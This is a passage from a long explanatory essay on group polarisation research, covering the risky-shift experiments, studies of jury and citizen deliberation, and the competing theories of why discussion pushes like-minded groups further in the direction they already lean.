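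Bem and colleagues also asked the participants to answer again in private after the group had decided. These answers showed the same increase in risk as the group decisions, so the members had apparently not just gone along with the others to reach agreement. In the terms used for Janis's cases, this looks like internalisation, not compliance. The increase was still there two to six weeks later. People who answered the questionnaire twice without any discussion did not change, so a second look at the problems was not enough to make people bolder.

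### Real stakes

The same three psychologists tried the experiment with money in *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups* (1964), because people advising an imaginary chess player had nothing of their own at stake. Male students chose how difficult a problem they would attempt, and harder problems paid more. Groups that discussed the choice picked harder problems than their members had picked on average. In a 1965 experiment, participants risked painful side effects from unpleasant smells. Smells with a higher chance of side effects paid more, but only to participants who escaped them. Groups again took more risk.

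St. Jean describes two further tests. Pruitt and Teger (1969) asked people to choose bets, alone and then in groups, and played one of the bets on a roulette wheel. The groups chose riskier bets. Siegel and Zajonc (1967) studied professional teams, each made up of a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a social worker. The teams discussed six of the standard dilemmas and six about mental health problems like those they dealt with at work, and they shifted towards risk equally on both sets. The clinical dilemmas were still hypothetical, but the result suggests that the risky shift isn't limited to strangers discussing unfamiliar questions.

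In *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, Runyan had groups agree on a gamble for a real or imaginary outsider. The level of risk was about the same in both cases. Groups of friends chose riskier gambles than groups of strangers, which slightly supports Janis's suspicion of close groups, though a riskier gamble isn't necessarily a worse one.

### Shifts towards caution

Some dilemmas moved groups towards caution, which does not fit the simplest reading of these results, that being in a group makes people like risk. Nordhøy reported cautious shifts as early as 1962, and later researchers found them regularly. One of the original 12 items, about a couple considering marriage despite some sharp recent arguments, tended to produce them.

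The scoring method made such exceptions easy to overlook. Suppose discussion lowers the odds people will accept by 1 in 10 on ten of the dilemmas and raises them by 1 in 10 on the other two. The total score falls by eight points, so a researcher who looks only at the total will report a shift towards risk, although two dilemmas shifted towards caution.

Although only a few dilemmas reliably produce caution, they are strong evidence against Bem and colleagues' theory that groups took risks because their members shared the blame for failure. If the theory were right, groups should take risks whatever the dilemma is about, so something in the content of each dilemma had to affect their choices.

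Stoner had discovered the risky shift, but his doctoral thesis, *The effect of general values on cautious and risky shifts* (1967), and an article the following year helped to show that groups can also shift towards caution. He examined the values that people widely hold about each kind of situation, and found that groups tended to shift towards whichever course those values favoured. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, recount that Myers and Arenson related the shift to the participants' own answers in 1972. They showed that groups move further in the direction of their original inclination, which need not be towards risk.

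### De Gaulle and the Americans

The social psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had by then removed risk from the experiment. For their 1969 study, they recruited French secondary-school students (140, all male, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*). The students marked how far they agreed or disagreed with statements about President Charles de Gaulle in one experiment and about Americans in another. They first answered alone, then discussed each statement in a small group until they agreed on a position, and then answered alone again.

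In a third experiment, students made something closer to a judgement of fact. They read statements about de Gaulle and rated how favourable each was to him, whether or not they agreed with it. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a 1973 review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, gives the averages for all three experiments. The last column below shows each shift divided by the length of the scale.

| What the students judged | Scale | Before discussion | After discussion | Shift as share of scale |
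|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to de Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 5% |
| Attitude to Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 | 8% |
| Statements that most rated as favourable to de Gaulle | 1 to 7 | 5.53 | 5.91 | 6% |
| Statements that most rated as unfavourable to him | 1 to 7 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 6% |

The students began slightly in favour of de Gaulle and slightly against Americans, and discussion strengthened both opinions. All four averages moved further from the middle of the scale on the side where they started, so discussion did not make the students more positive or more negative in general. The effect persisted in the private answers they gave afterwards, as it had in the risk experiments.

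These students' average attitude to Americans moved from between neutral and the mildest negative answer to just past the mildest negative answer. In this literature, an answer counts as "more extreme" whenever it is further from the neutral point, but these students did not become extremists.

Moscovici and Zavalloni concluded that the risky shift was one case of a general effect, which they called group polarisation. Rating de Gaulle involves no risk, so a theory about risk could not explain their results. Polarisation could also explain the choice dilemmas. Discussion moves a group further in the direction most members already lean, which looks like a taste for risk when they favour the bold course and like timidity when they favour safety. Moscovici and Zavalloni suspected that discussion makes people more involved in an issue and surer of their position, but others soon proposed competing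 explanations.

One difficulty with this account is that the neutral point is much harder to find on the choice dilemmas than on a scale of agreement. Odds of 5 in 10 are near the middle of the printed options, but a person who demands them isn't necessarily neutral about risk, because whether 5 in 10 is bold or timid depends on what Mr G could gain and lose. This makes it easy to claim, once a group has become bolder, that it must have been leaning that way. A fair test therefore has to identify the leaning from the private answers, before anyone knows how the group will move.

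### Discussions of race

Unlike the French study, David Myers and George Bishop (1970) sorted students by opinion. They put American high-school students who were relatively prejudiced about race into some groups and relatively unprejudiced students into others. The groups discussed statements about race relations, which students rated on a scale from −9 to +9. They did not have to reach agreement, so the need to settle on one answer cannot explain any shift.

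Lamm and colleagues report that the prejudiced groups' average moved from about −1.1 to −3.0 and the other groups' average from 2.9 to 3.4. The gap between them widened from about 4.0 points to 6.4. Students who answered twice without discussing race showed no such change.

Sunstein (2009) presents the finding symmetrically, with prejudiced white people becoming more prejudiced after talking to one another and unprejudiced white people becoming less so. But the average shifts were unequal. The prejudiced groups account for about four fifths of the increase in distance between the two kinds of group, and the unprejudiced groups moved by less than 3% of the scale. Lamm and colleagues list the difference between the two shifts as the result, so the experiment is better evidence that the two kinds of group moved apart than that discussion made unprejudiced students noticeably more tolerant.

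### How large and how general is the effect?

Polarisation is one of the better-replicated findings in social psychology. Brauer and colleagues count more than 200 studies, in laboratories and elsewhere, and cite two standard reviews, by Myers and Helmut Lamm (1976) and Daniel Isenberg (1986). Sunstein adds that the research covers more than a dozen countries, including Afghanistan, New Zealand and Taiwan.

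The shifts are mostly small. The table in Lamm and colleagues allows the same calculation for three more experiments. When students in a 1969 study by Willem Doise rated their own school, the average moved by about 4% of the scale, from −0.34 to −0.60. Colin Fraser, Celia Gouge and Michael Billig (1971) used choice dilemmas with a seven-point scale on which 1 was the riskiest answer. On dilemmas where most people leaned towards risk, the average moved from 2.42 to 1.67, or 12.5% of the scale. Where most leaned towards caution, it moved from 5.27 to 5.45, only 3%, and that shift was not statistically significant. Gouge and Fraser (1972) found shifts of 8% and 2% when groups discussed social issues. Across all the experiments, the median shift is about 6%, or 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

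A small average shift can still matter. One member changing sides may be enough to reverse a committee's majority vote, and a group's average can cross the threshold for action even when nobody has moved far. But the experiments do not show that an hour of conversation among like-minded people usually turns moderates into fanatics.

The effect also depends on the members' initial views. Brauer and colleagues describe it as reliable when all the members lean the same way at the start. Lamm and colleagues require only that most members lean the same way, and they call it misleading to speak of a general shift to extremes. An evenly divided group has no shared leaning for discussion to strengthen.

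Researchers often have to assemble groups whose members already lean the same way. Brauer and colleagues brought 204 students to the laboratory and kept the 140 whom a computer could place in groups of four that were on the same side of five political issues. They also included a sixth issue on which the four disagreed, because students in a trial run had quickly noticed that they agreed about everything and stopped taking the experiment seriously. Many real groups, such as party branches and campaign teams, are like-minded, but others are not. The 200 laboratory successes provide little evidence of how often ordinary groups are like-minded.

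### Whose opinion becomes more extreme?

The group's average reliably becomes more extreme, as EBSCO's *Group Polarization* notes in summarising Myers and Lamm. The typical member doesn't necessarily do so. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people who rate a proposal at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5, an average of +1.5. After discussion the only opponent moves to 0 and nobody else changes, so the average rises to +2 and the group has polarised.

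Yet no one in this group ended up with a more extreme opinion. The four ratings started 5, 2, 1 and 2 points from neutral, an average of 2.5, and ended 5, 2, 1 and 0 points away, an average of 2. The group's position became more extreme because the opponent moved to neutral, even though that made its members more moderate on average.

Kogan and Wallach (1966) found that participants' individual judgements did not become more extreme after discussion, and if anything became less so. Doise later reanalysed the same data and found that the group averages had become more extreme. A report of polarisation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two the researchers measured.

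In some experiments, individual members do become more extreme. Myers and Bishop (1971) found this, but they used only issues on which their participants already leaned clearly to one side, averaging more than one point from neutral on a scale from −3 to +3. Few participants disagreed with the majority, so any shift had to come largely from people who already agreed with it. Lamm and colleagues thought the finding important and wanted someone to replicate it. They suspected that most of the polarisation in earlier experiments came from dissenters moving towards the majority.

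The difference matters for how a group makes mistakes because, if the majority also becomes more extreme, the group may adopt a position that hardly any member would have supported before the discussion.

### When is a shift an error?

None of these experiments shows that discussion made anyone's judgement worse, because the researchers had no correct answers to compare the judgements with. The chess problem comes close to having a correct answer. If Mr G cares only about winning and draws are impossible, he should try the manoeuvre whenever its chance of success is higher than his chance of winning by ordinary play.

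If Mr G would win 2 times in 10 in ordinary play, the right answer is 2. The five advisers in the earlier example averaged 4.6, which is 2.6 too high, and their group decision of 3 is only 1 too high, so the risky shift removed more than half of the error. But if he would win 4.5 times in 10, the shift raised the error from 0.1 to 1.5, which would be error amplification. The questionnaire doesn't give Mr G's chances in ordinary play, so nobody can tell which happened. His chances are presumably poor, because he is a low-ranked player facing the favourite, so the groups that told him to gamble may well have given better advice than their members did alone.

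Even when groups bet real money, a shift towards risk is not necessarily a mistake. Every bet in Pruitt and Teger's experiment had an expected value of zero, so a player would break even over a long series. The riskier bets that groups chose made their winnings more variable, but no higher or lower on average. Choosing them would be a mistake for somebody who could not afford to lose, but otherwise it is a matter of taste.

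People don't agree on a right opinion of de Gaulle, but most would say that more racial prejudice is worse. By that standard, discussion made some of Myers and Bishop's groups worse and others slightly better, depending on how prejudiced they were beforehand.

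## Do jurors and citizens also shift after discussion?

Most early experiments on group polarisation used students. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran a similar experiment with ordinary citizens, using current political issues, and reported the results in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007).

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

The researchers recruited 63 people from two cities in Colorado: Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. They formed ten like-minded groups, each from a single city. The groups discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should give preference to members of disadvantaged groups, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants first rated each proposal privately, on a scale where 10 meant the strongest agreement.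 The groups then had 15 minutes per issue to try to agree on an answer, and afterwards participants rated the proposals privately again.

Boulder's overall average rose from 8.07 to 8.50, while the average in Colorado Springs fell from 3.48 to 2.26. The gap between the cities grew by more than a third, from 4.59 points to 6.24. Colorado Springs accounts for about three quarters of the increase, perhaps partly because Boulder started nearer the end of the scale and had less room to move.

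In 26 of the 30 discussions, the group moved further in the direction of its initial leaning. If each discussion were equally likely to go either way, at least 26 would do so about 3 times in 100,000. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because each group held three of the discussions and one forceful member could have influenced all three, but chance is still not a plausible explanation.

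If the questions have right answers, discussion must have amplified error in at least one city, although the ratings don't show which city was right. Taking the three issues together, Colorado Springs moved closer to the truth only if the truth lies below 2.87, which is halfway between its averages before and after discussion. Boulder moved closer only if the truth lies above 8.29. Both conditions cannot hold, and if the truth lies between those two points, discussion took both cities further from it. The argument fails for questions that are purely about values and have no right answer, which some people would say of civil unions.

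Members also came to agree with one another more. The median spread of opinion within groups fell from 1.17 to 0.69, or by 41%.

The experiment has two obvious weaknesses. One is that participants were told to seek agreement, and people who have just accepted a common answer may repeat it in private to be consistent. That would explain why opinions within a group converged, but not why they converged on a position more extreme than the group's initial average. Myers and Bishop's school students had also polarised without having to agree on anything.

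The other weakness is that the Colorado study had no control group that answered twice without a discussion in between, and people's answers can change just because they have thought about a question again. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much. About 7,200 people in its control groups answered the same questions twice without discussing them. The variance of their answers typically fell by 6 or 7%, which is a fall of only about 3% in standard deviation. The comparison is rough, because these figures describe whole populations and not small groups, but rethinking the questions seems unlikely to account for much of the 41%.

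### Mock juries

In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. The juries considered punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish a defendant. Jurors recorded their own judgements before deliberating, so the researchers could compare each jury's verdict with the median of its members' earlier judgements, which is what a statistical group would have produced.

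When juries rated on a fixed scale how severely to punish the defendant, deliberation polarised them, raising high ratings and lowering low ones. When juries chose a sum of money, however, their awards were systematically higher than the median sum their members had favoured beforehand. Schkade and colleagues called this the severity shift. In 27% of these juries, the award was at least as high as the highest sum any member had favoured before deliberating.

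A jury's award can exceed the median of its members' initial preferences even if no argument pushed the jury upwards. Suppose six jurors privately favour $100,000, $200,000, $400,000, $600,000, $1 million and $5 million. Their median is $500,000, but their mean is about $1.2 million because one juror wants a very large award. If the jury compromised on the mean, its award would be more than double the median. But averaging could not produce an award of $5 million or more, so it does not explain the 27%.

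Schkade and colleagues' explanation is that arguments for a higher award are easier to make than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants to punish a large company can say that it would hardly notice a smaller sum. A juror who wants a lower award has to explain why a particular amount is enough, with no obvious amount to point to. This is plausible, but it does not fit the severity ratings, where lenient juries became more lenient. If the harsher side always had the better arguments, those juries should have become harsher. The harsher side therefore seems to have the advantage only once the jury has accepted that the defendant deserves punishment and is just deciding the amount.

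Polarisation is defined by a group's initial leaning. A rating scale has a midpoint, so a jury can lean towards severity or leniency. Dollar awards start at zero and have no upper limit, so they have no neutral point, and the jury has no initial leaning in the usual sense. The severity shift is therefore better understood as a separate effect, in which the kind of question determines the direction of movement.

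We can't measure the juries' error directly, because punitive damages have no correct amount. But if two juries hear the same case and one awards ten times as much as the other, at least one of them must be badly wrong. Individual jurors' awards were already erratic, and deliberation made them more so. Taking the median of six separate awards would normally make the results less erratic, since one juror's extreme figure barely changes it. For dollar awards, the statistical jury therefore looks better than the deliberating one, at least in consistency. These were mock cases and nobody had to pay, so the sums may not be realistic.

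### Deliberative Polls

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the Deliberative Poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had a good opportunity to consider it. The organisers recruit a random sample of the population and randomly assign participants to small groups. Everyone receives a balanced briefing in advance. Moderators guide the discussions lightly, and between discussions the participants question panels of experts who disagree. Participants give their opinions in anonymous questionnaires before and after, and no group has to reach agreement.

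Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, combined 21 of these polls, most of them in the United States and Britain. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. The researchers put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

Groups moved further in the direction of their initial leaning in only 45% of cases. On average they moved towards the neutral point by 0.022, or about 2% of the scale, whereas the median shift in the early experiments was about 6% away from it. Opinions within groups converged in about 60% of cases, but by very little. Luskin and colleagues also found that groups moved towards the initial views of their men, their better-educated members or their richer members slightly less than half the time.

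In the polls, the average participant's opinion moved by 0.203, about a fifth of the scale, but much of this movement cancelled out because people moved in different directions.

Luskin and colleagues infer that the participants were mainly weighing arguments rather than seeking approval, because approval-seeking should produce polarisation and convergence. The inference is reasonable, but at least part of the result has a simpler explanation. They count any group with an average above 0.5 as leaning in favour, so a group at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.90. Random assignment tends to produce mixed groups, and a nearly evenly divided group would move away from the neutral point about half the time even if nobody weighed any arguments.

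The polls also cannot show which of their features matters, because they differ from the Colorado experiment in several ways at once: the mix of opinions, the briefings, the moderators, the experts and the lack of any requirement to agree.

### Like-minded groups with and without rules

*Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, by Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015), reports an experiment on immigration in Finland that separated some of these features. The researchers surveyed people to see whether their attitudes were permissive or restrictive, then randomly assigned them to like-minded groups or to mixed groups with four members from each side. All the groups followed the norms of deliberation. The like-minded groups did not polarise, which suggests that something other than a mixture of opinions can also prevent polarisation.

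Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund varied the rules of discussion in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019). They formed like-minded groups of people with either positive or negative attitudes to Finland's Swedish-speaking minority. They then randomly assigned participants to discuss the minority with or without deliberative norms. Only the groups without these norms polarised.

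Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, describe the procedure in more detail, using data from 187 Finnish speakers who discussed the status of Swedish in 2014, when the issue was contentious. In the recruitment survey, 73% agreed that studying Swedish should be voluntary, although 60% considered the language an essential part of Finnish society.

Half of the groups in this study received neither rules nor a moderator. In the others, a moderator introduced the rules, asking participants to let everyone speak, listen, treat others with respect, stay open to other views, and give reasons that others could assess. The moderator stayed neutral and stepped in only if the discussion stalled or lost its focus, or if somebody clearly broke a rule. In like-minded groups, the moderator also had to encourage members to examine their own arguments critically and to remember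 that people outside the group might have legitimate reasons for disagreeing. Opinions tended to become more extreme only in the groups without rules.

This is the most direct evidence that procedure matters, because the groups were like-minded in both conditions and were randomly assigned to have rules or not. But Lindell and colleagues deliberately tested the rules and the moderator as a package, so either might account for most of the effect. With 187 people, the study may also have been too small to detect a slight shift in the groups with rules. The Finnish papers on Swedish share several authors, a topic and a basic design, so they should not count as two independent confirmations.

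### Opinions can change without polarising

Goyal and colleagues analysed two large online polls, held with the technology company Meta in 2022 and 2023, about rules for virtual worlds and for generative AI. The organisers randomly assigned people to deliberate or to a control group that only filled in the questionnaires, which allows a comparison between deliberating and just answering twice. Altogether 7,871 people deliberated, in small groups with an automated moderator that limited each speaking turn to 45 seconds.

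After deliberation, disagreement, measured by the variance of opinions among all participants, increased on 39% of the questions in 2022 and 9% in 2023. In the control groups, it increased on 3% and 2%, and opinions almost always moved slightly closer together. Even a carefully organised discussion therefore sometimes leaves people more divided than before. However, these figures measure the spread of opinion across all participants and do not show that the small groups polarised.

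Goyal and colleagues also measured how far deliberation changed the order of people's opinions. Imagine lining up all the participants from the strongest opponent of a proposal to its strongest supporter, before and after the poll. If everyone becomes more extreme in the same proportion, the order stays the same. If some supporters develop doubts while some opponents are won over, it changes. The measure they used, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of participants:

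τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

The share of pairs that reversed is therefore (1 − τ) / 2. In 2022 the median τ was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for the control group, so about 37.6% of pairs reversed with deliberation and 35.2% without it. In 2023 the figures were about 33.7% and 30.8%. Deliberation reversed only two or three more pairs in every hundred, though the difference appeared on almost every question and Goyal and colleagues call the reordering substantial. Most of the reordering would have happened anyway, because people answer survey questions inconsistently.

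People with extreme opinions also moved slightly more towards the average if they had deliberated. Some of these effects may come from the briefings and expert panels, since the control groups had neither.

A third event, in 2021, had 617 participants from American colleges and universities, in 116 groups, and no control group. Goyal and colleagues had a language model rate each of 6,232 statements as opposing, neutral or supportive towards the proposal under discussion, on a scale from 0 to 2. Groups whose average statement was one point more supportive tended to shift 1.6 points more towards support, on an opinion scale from 0 to 10. Among people who had said nothing about the proposal, the difference was 1.2 points.

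The result for silent participants is useful because they cannot have talked themselves into a position. But the same briefing may have shaped both their opinions and the speakers' statements, so the result does not prove that the statements caused the shift. If the statements did cause it, like-minded groups are at a disadvantage, because most of what their members hear will favour one side.

The association was also stronger in rooms where people gave more examples or anecdotes to justify their views, but not in rooms where they introduced more new ideas. Examples and anecdotes can persuade people whether or not the argument is sound.

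The wider literature is similarly divided. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 80 papers, in which about as many papers reported that deliberation increased polarisation as reported a decrease. Because researchers define polarisation differently and study very different kinds of groups, the even split is little help in predicting what any particular group will do.

### One-sided and two-sided groups

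In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and MIT compared one-sided and two-sided groups within the same experiment. They had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy by text for ten minutes, in groups of three with no moderator. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Groups did not have to agree on anything.

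Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7. Li and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from the neutral point of 4, which gives a scale from 0 to 3.

| | Groups | Extremity before discussion | Extremity after discussion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 88 | 2.08 | 2.39 | +0.32 |
| Two-sided | 303 | 1.92 | 1.96 | +0.04 (not significant) |

A change of 0.32 is about 5% of the distance from 1 to 7, very close to the median shift in the early experiments. Ten minutes of typed discussion with two strangers was apparently enough to reproduce the classic effect.

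Li and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one-sided groups, though. They wanted every group to contain a supporter and an opponent, but too many recruits held the same opinion on two of the policies. More than half of the groups discussing broadcasting were one-sided, compared with 17% of those discussing facial recognition and none of those discussing Medicaid. The difference between one-sided and mixed groups could therefore partly reflect the topics they discussed. The one-sided groups' increase was still 0.23 points larger after adjusting for topic, initial opinions and demographics, so topic is probably not the main explanation.

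The result for two-sided groups measures change in individuals, not in group averages. A group's average can move further from neutral while its members become more moderate, as in Lamm and colleagues' example of the lone opponent who moved to neutral. The figure of +0.04 shows that people in mixed groups hardly became more extreme, but majorities may still have won over their dissenters.

The experiment mainly tested a way of preparing people for discussion. Li and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different activities before they met their group. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think, without taking a side. Others wrote answers to similar questions, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

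The chatbot improved the discussions by one measure. A language model scored the messages on qualities such as giving reasons, respecting other arguments and looking for compromise, and groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups. Almost all of the gain came from two-sided groups, and the difference in one-sided groups was close to zero. Before the discussion, participants who had used the chatbot also reported understanding their opponents' reasons slightly better.

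The chatbot had much less effect on people's final opinions. From the start of the experiment to the end, the average opinion moved by 0.73 points with the chatbot and 0.79 in the control condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had used the chatbot made more of their changes before the discussion and fewer during it.

In one-sided groups, extremity rose during discussion by 0.24 points after the chatbot, 0.35 after written reflection and 0.36 after the video. These differences were not statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, the increases were 0.34, 0.45 and 0.38, so much of the chatbot's apparent benefit disappears. Written reflection made people slightly more extreme before they had talked to anyone. Thinking hard about an issue beforehand does not seem to protect a like-minded group from polarising, at least in this form. The Finnish moderators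 may have succeeded because they could intervene while people were talking, but no experiment has compared the two methods directly.

### Composition and procedure together

The studies of political opinion fit into a simple table:

| | Free discussion | Discussion with rules and a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | Polarised in Colorado, in the Finnish study of Swedish, and in the one-sided groups of Li and colleagues | Did not polarise in either Finnish experiment |
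| Mixed groups | Members hardly became more extreme in the two-sided groups of Li and colleagues | Moved slightly towards neutral in the polls that Luskin and colleagues combined |

Polarisation appears when members already lean the same way and nothing in the procedure makes them consider the other side. Changing either condition seems to prevent most of it. The evidence on group composition is broader, coming from many laboratories over several decades, while the evidence on discussion rules comes mainly from Finland. None of these experiments compared like-minded and mixed groups both with and without such rules, so differences between countries, topics and measures may explain some of the pattern.

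Groups can polarise even when the discussion is short and members don't have to agree on an answer. The main proposed explanations for why a shared leaning has this effect are that members hear mostly arguments for one side and that they compare themselves with one another.

The mock juries' dollar awards do not fit the table. They rose because of the kind of decision the jurors had to make, whether or not the jurors had initially favoured severe punishment. A mix of opinions would probably not protect a jury from this shift if everyone in the room finds it easier to argue for a higher award.

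## Why does discussion push a group further instead of to its average?

People who hear one another's judgements often settle near the middle. In 1936 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light was moving. The light was still but appeared to move, and people who heard one another's estimates converged on a middle value. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, contrasts this with group polarisation and points out that Sherif's groups had no discussion. If discussion only led members to move towards the group's average, that average would stay where it was. It moves outwards only if moderate members shift outwards by more than extreme members shift inwards.

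Since the 1970s, the two dominant explanations have been that members hear new arguments and that they compare themselves with other members. The cause affects whether polarisation is likely to be a mistake, because new evidence may justify a shift, while a desire to look good does not.

### Persuasive arguments

The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur proposed that every issue has a pool of arguments on each side. Each person knows some of these arguments and forms an opinion by weighing them. When most members lean one way, most of the arguments they bring to the discussion favour that side, and each member hears some of them for the first time. In their account, these new arguments push the group further in that direction, which is a form of informational influence.

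Suppose three members each know two arguments for a proposal and one against, so each has a net balance of one in favour. If all nine arguments are different, the members pool six for and three against, and everyone's balance rises to three. If all three members know the same arguments, the pool is still two for and one against. Nobody hears a new argument, so the theory predicts no shift.

Moving further can be reasonable. Suppose each argument is independent evidence that doubles the odds in favour of its side. Before the discussion, each member should think the odds are 2 to 1 that the proposal is right, or 67%. After hearing all nine arguments, they should think the odds are 8 to 1, or 89%.

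But Brauer and colleagues note that people are more likely to voice arguments that support their initial opinion. If each member mentions both arguments in favour and keeps quiet about the one against, everyone ends up knowing six arguments in favour and only their own argument against. The odds then look like 32 to 1, or 97%. The group was right to become more confident, but the full set of arguments justifies only 89%.

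If the theory is right, the size of a shift should depend on the arguments members hear. Bishop and Myers found in 1974 that the number of arguments and the side they favoured predicted it well. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, reported that the number of arguments and their persuasiveness both affected the shift. They concluded that a version of the theory in which people average the arguments they know was incomplete, because it left out the effect of number. In the example above, if each argument for the proposal counts as +1 and each argument against as −1, the average is 1/3 before the discussion and 3/9 after it, so averaging would predict no shift.

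### Social comparison

According to social comparison theory, people want to hold the views their group values, and to hold them a little more strongly than the average member. The psychologist Roger Brown wrote in 1974 that to be virtuous is to differ from the average "in the right direction and to the right degree". Before a discussion, people tend to underestimate how far others share their view, so they think they already hold it more strongly than average.

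In one dilemma used in this research, a writer of cheap westerns is considering attempting a serious novel. A typical person would advise her to try if the chance of success was 4 in 10, but guesses that most others would want 5 or 6 in 10. When this person learns that the others also said 4, they realise they are no bolder than average and may move to 3. In another version of the theory, people held back at first because they expected others to disapprove, and now feel free to say what they always preferred.

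The first version does not explain very well where the movement stops. If three people all move from 4 to 3, none of them is ahead of the others, so they have the same reason to move again.

Both versions imply that people should shift when they learn others' positions, even if they hear no arguments. Myers tested this in 1978 by showing people how others had answered choice dilemmas. Participants became bolder on dilemmas where most people favoured risk and more careful where most favoured caution. Such shifts are usually smaller than those after a discussion, but averaging would have produced no overall shift.

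In 1976, Robert Baron and a colleague, Roper, used Sherif's point of light in a new experiment. They told people that seeing a lot of movement was a sign of intelligence. People who heard one another's estimates then moved towards larger ones instead of just converging on the middle. Persuasive arguments about how far a light seemed to move are hard to think of, so this result favours social comparison as the explanation.

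### Separating arguments from positions

In ordinary conversation, someone who gives three reasons for taking a gamble also reveals that they favour it. Burnstein and Vinokur (1973) therefore arranged discussions in which members heard arguments but could not tell where the speakers stood. Opinions still shifted, so people do not need to know one another's positions to polarise.

Burnstein and Vinokur also offered an explanation for why people shifted in experiments where they saw only others' positions. Someone who learns that others chose differently may wonder why, and think of new arguments without hearing any. In their 1975 experiment, people who had learned others' choices shifted only if they then had a chance to think about the same dilemma. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), Burnstein and Vinokur concluded that comparison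 was neither necessary nor sufficient for polarisation. They were replying to Glenn Sanders and Baron, who thought that comparison supplied the motive to shift and that arguments made shifting easier.

The reply is ingenious, but it makes the arguments theory harder to refute, since unspoken thoughts could explain almost any shift. It also fits poorly with the point-of-light experiment. Burnstein and Vinokur ended their article by speculating about how to extend the theory to settings with few arguments, which suggests they saw the difficulty.

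A better test uses a case where the theories predict opposite results. Both predict polarisation when most members lean the same way. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978), Vinokur and Burnstein instead studied groups split into two camps of similar size. They took social comparison theory to mean that members compare themselves with their own camp, so the camps should move apart. If arguments matter, the gap should narrow, because each camp should hear many new arguments from the other. For example, if one person knows two arguments for and one against, another knows one for and two against, and all six are different, pooling them leaves both people with three on each side.

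In two experiments with 455 students, the camps moved much closer together. The whole group's average also polarised, but by much less. The camps converged less on more popular topics, presumably because people have already heard most of the arguments about a familiar issue. Vinokur and Burnstein took this difference as further support for their explanation.

This is strong evidence that arguments from the other side can moderate people. It is weaker evidence against social comparison, because members may have compared themselves with everyone in the room, not just their own camp. If they did, the theory would not predict that the camps move apart, because an evenly divided group has no clearly valued direction in which members could try to get ahead of each other.

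### A norm set against outsiders

The psychologist John Turner and colleagues offered a different explanation, self-categorisation theory. When people think of themselves as members of a group, they conform to the position they see as most typical of it. This position is close to those of fellow members but far from those of outsiders, so it may be more extreme than the group's average. Diane Mackie, Craig McGarty and others helped develop this account.

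Turner and colleagues measured how typical a position is with the meta-contrast ratio:

ratio = average distance from outsiders / average distance from the other members

Suppose four members rate a proposal at +1, +2, +3 and +4 on a scale from −5 to +5, so their average is +2.5. The member with the highest ratio holds the most typical position.

| Member's position | Ratio if all outsiders are at −2 | Ratio if all outsiders are at +5 |
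|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| +2 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| +3 | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| +4 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

If the outsiders oppose the proposal, the norm is +3, and members who conform to it polarise. If the outsiders support it more strongly than the group does, the norm is +2, and conformity moves the group towards neutral. The other theories do not predict that a group's shift depends on whom it contrasts itself with.

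The evidence for this is mixed. Hogg, Turner and Davidson reported in 1990 that groups discussing choice dilemmas converged on norms more extreme than their initial averages, as the theory predicts. Mackie and Joel Cooper (1984) played students a recording of a discussion. The students moved towards the speakers' view much more when they thought the speakers belonged to a group they were about to join than when they thought the speakers belonged to another group. The arguments were identical, so their content cannot fully explain the difference.

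Krizan and Baron tested the role of outsiders more directly in *Group polarization and choice-dilemmas* (2007). They told some participants, but not others, where outside groups stood. Both sets of participants polarised to the same degree, and their ratings suggested that they rarely thought about outside groups unprompted. This is a serious problem for the theory, because groups in most of the classic experiments had no rival group to contrast themselves with.

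Shared identity may still make polarisation stronger. Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, an extract from a 2015 book by Sunstein and Hastie, treats shared identity mainly as a reason members trust one another's arguments and fear one another's disapproval. This explanation seems to fit the evidence better than one in which contrast with outsiders is the main cause.

### Repetition and corroboration

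Stating an opinion may also strengthen it, whatever the others in the discussion say. In a 1992 experiment by Downing, Judd and Brauer, attitudes to political issues became more extreme when people stated them more often, even without any group discussion. This may be because people who return to an issue focus more and more on whatever fits their overall view of it. The same tendency may explain why written reflection made people slightly more extreme in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

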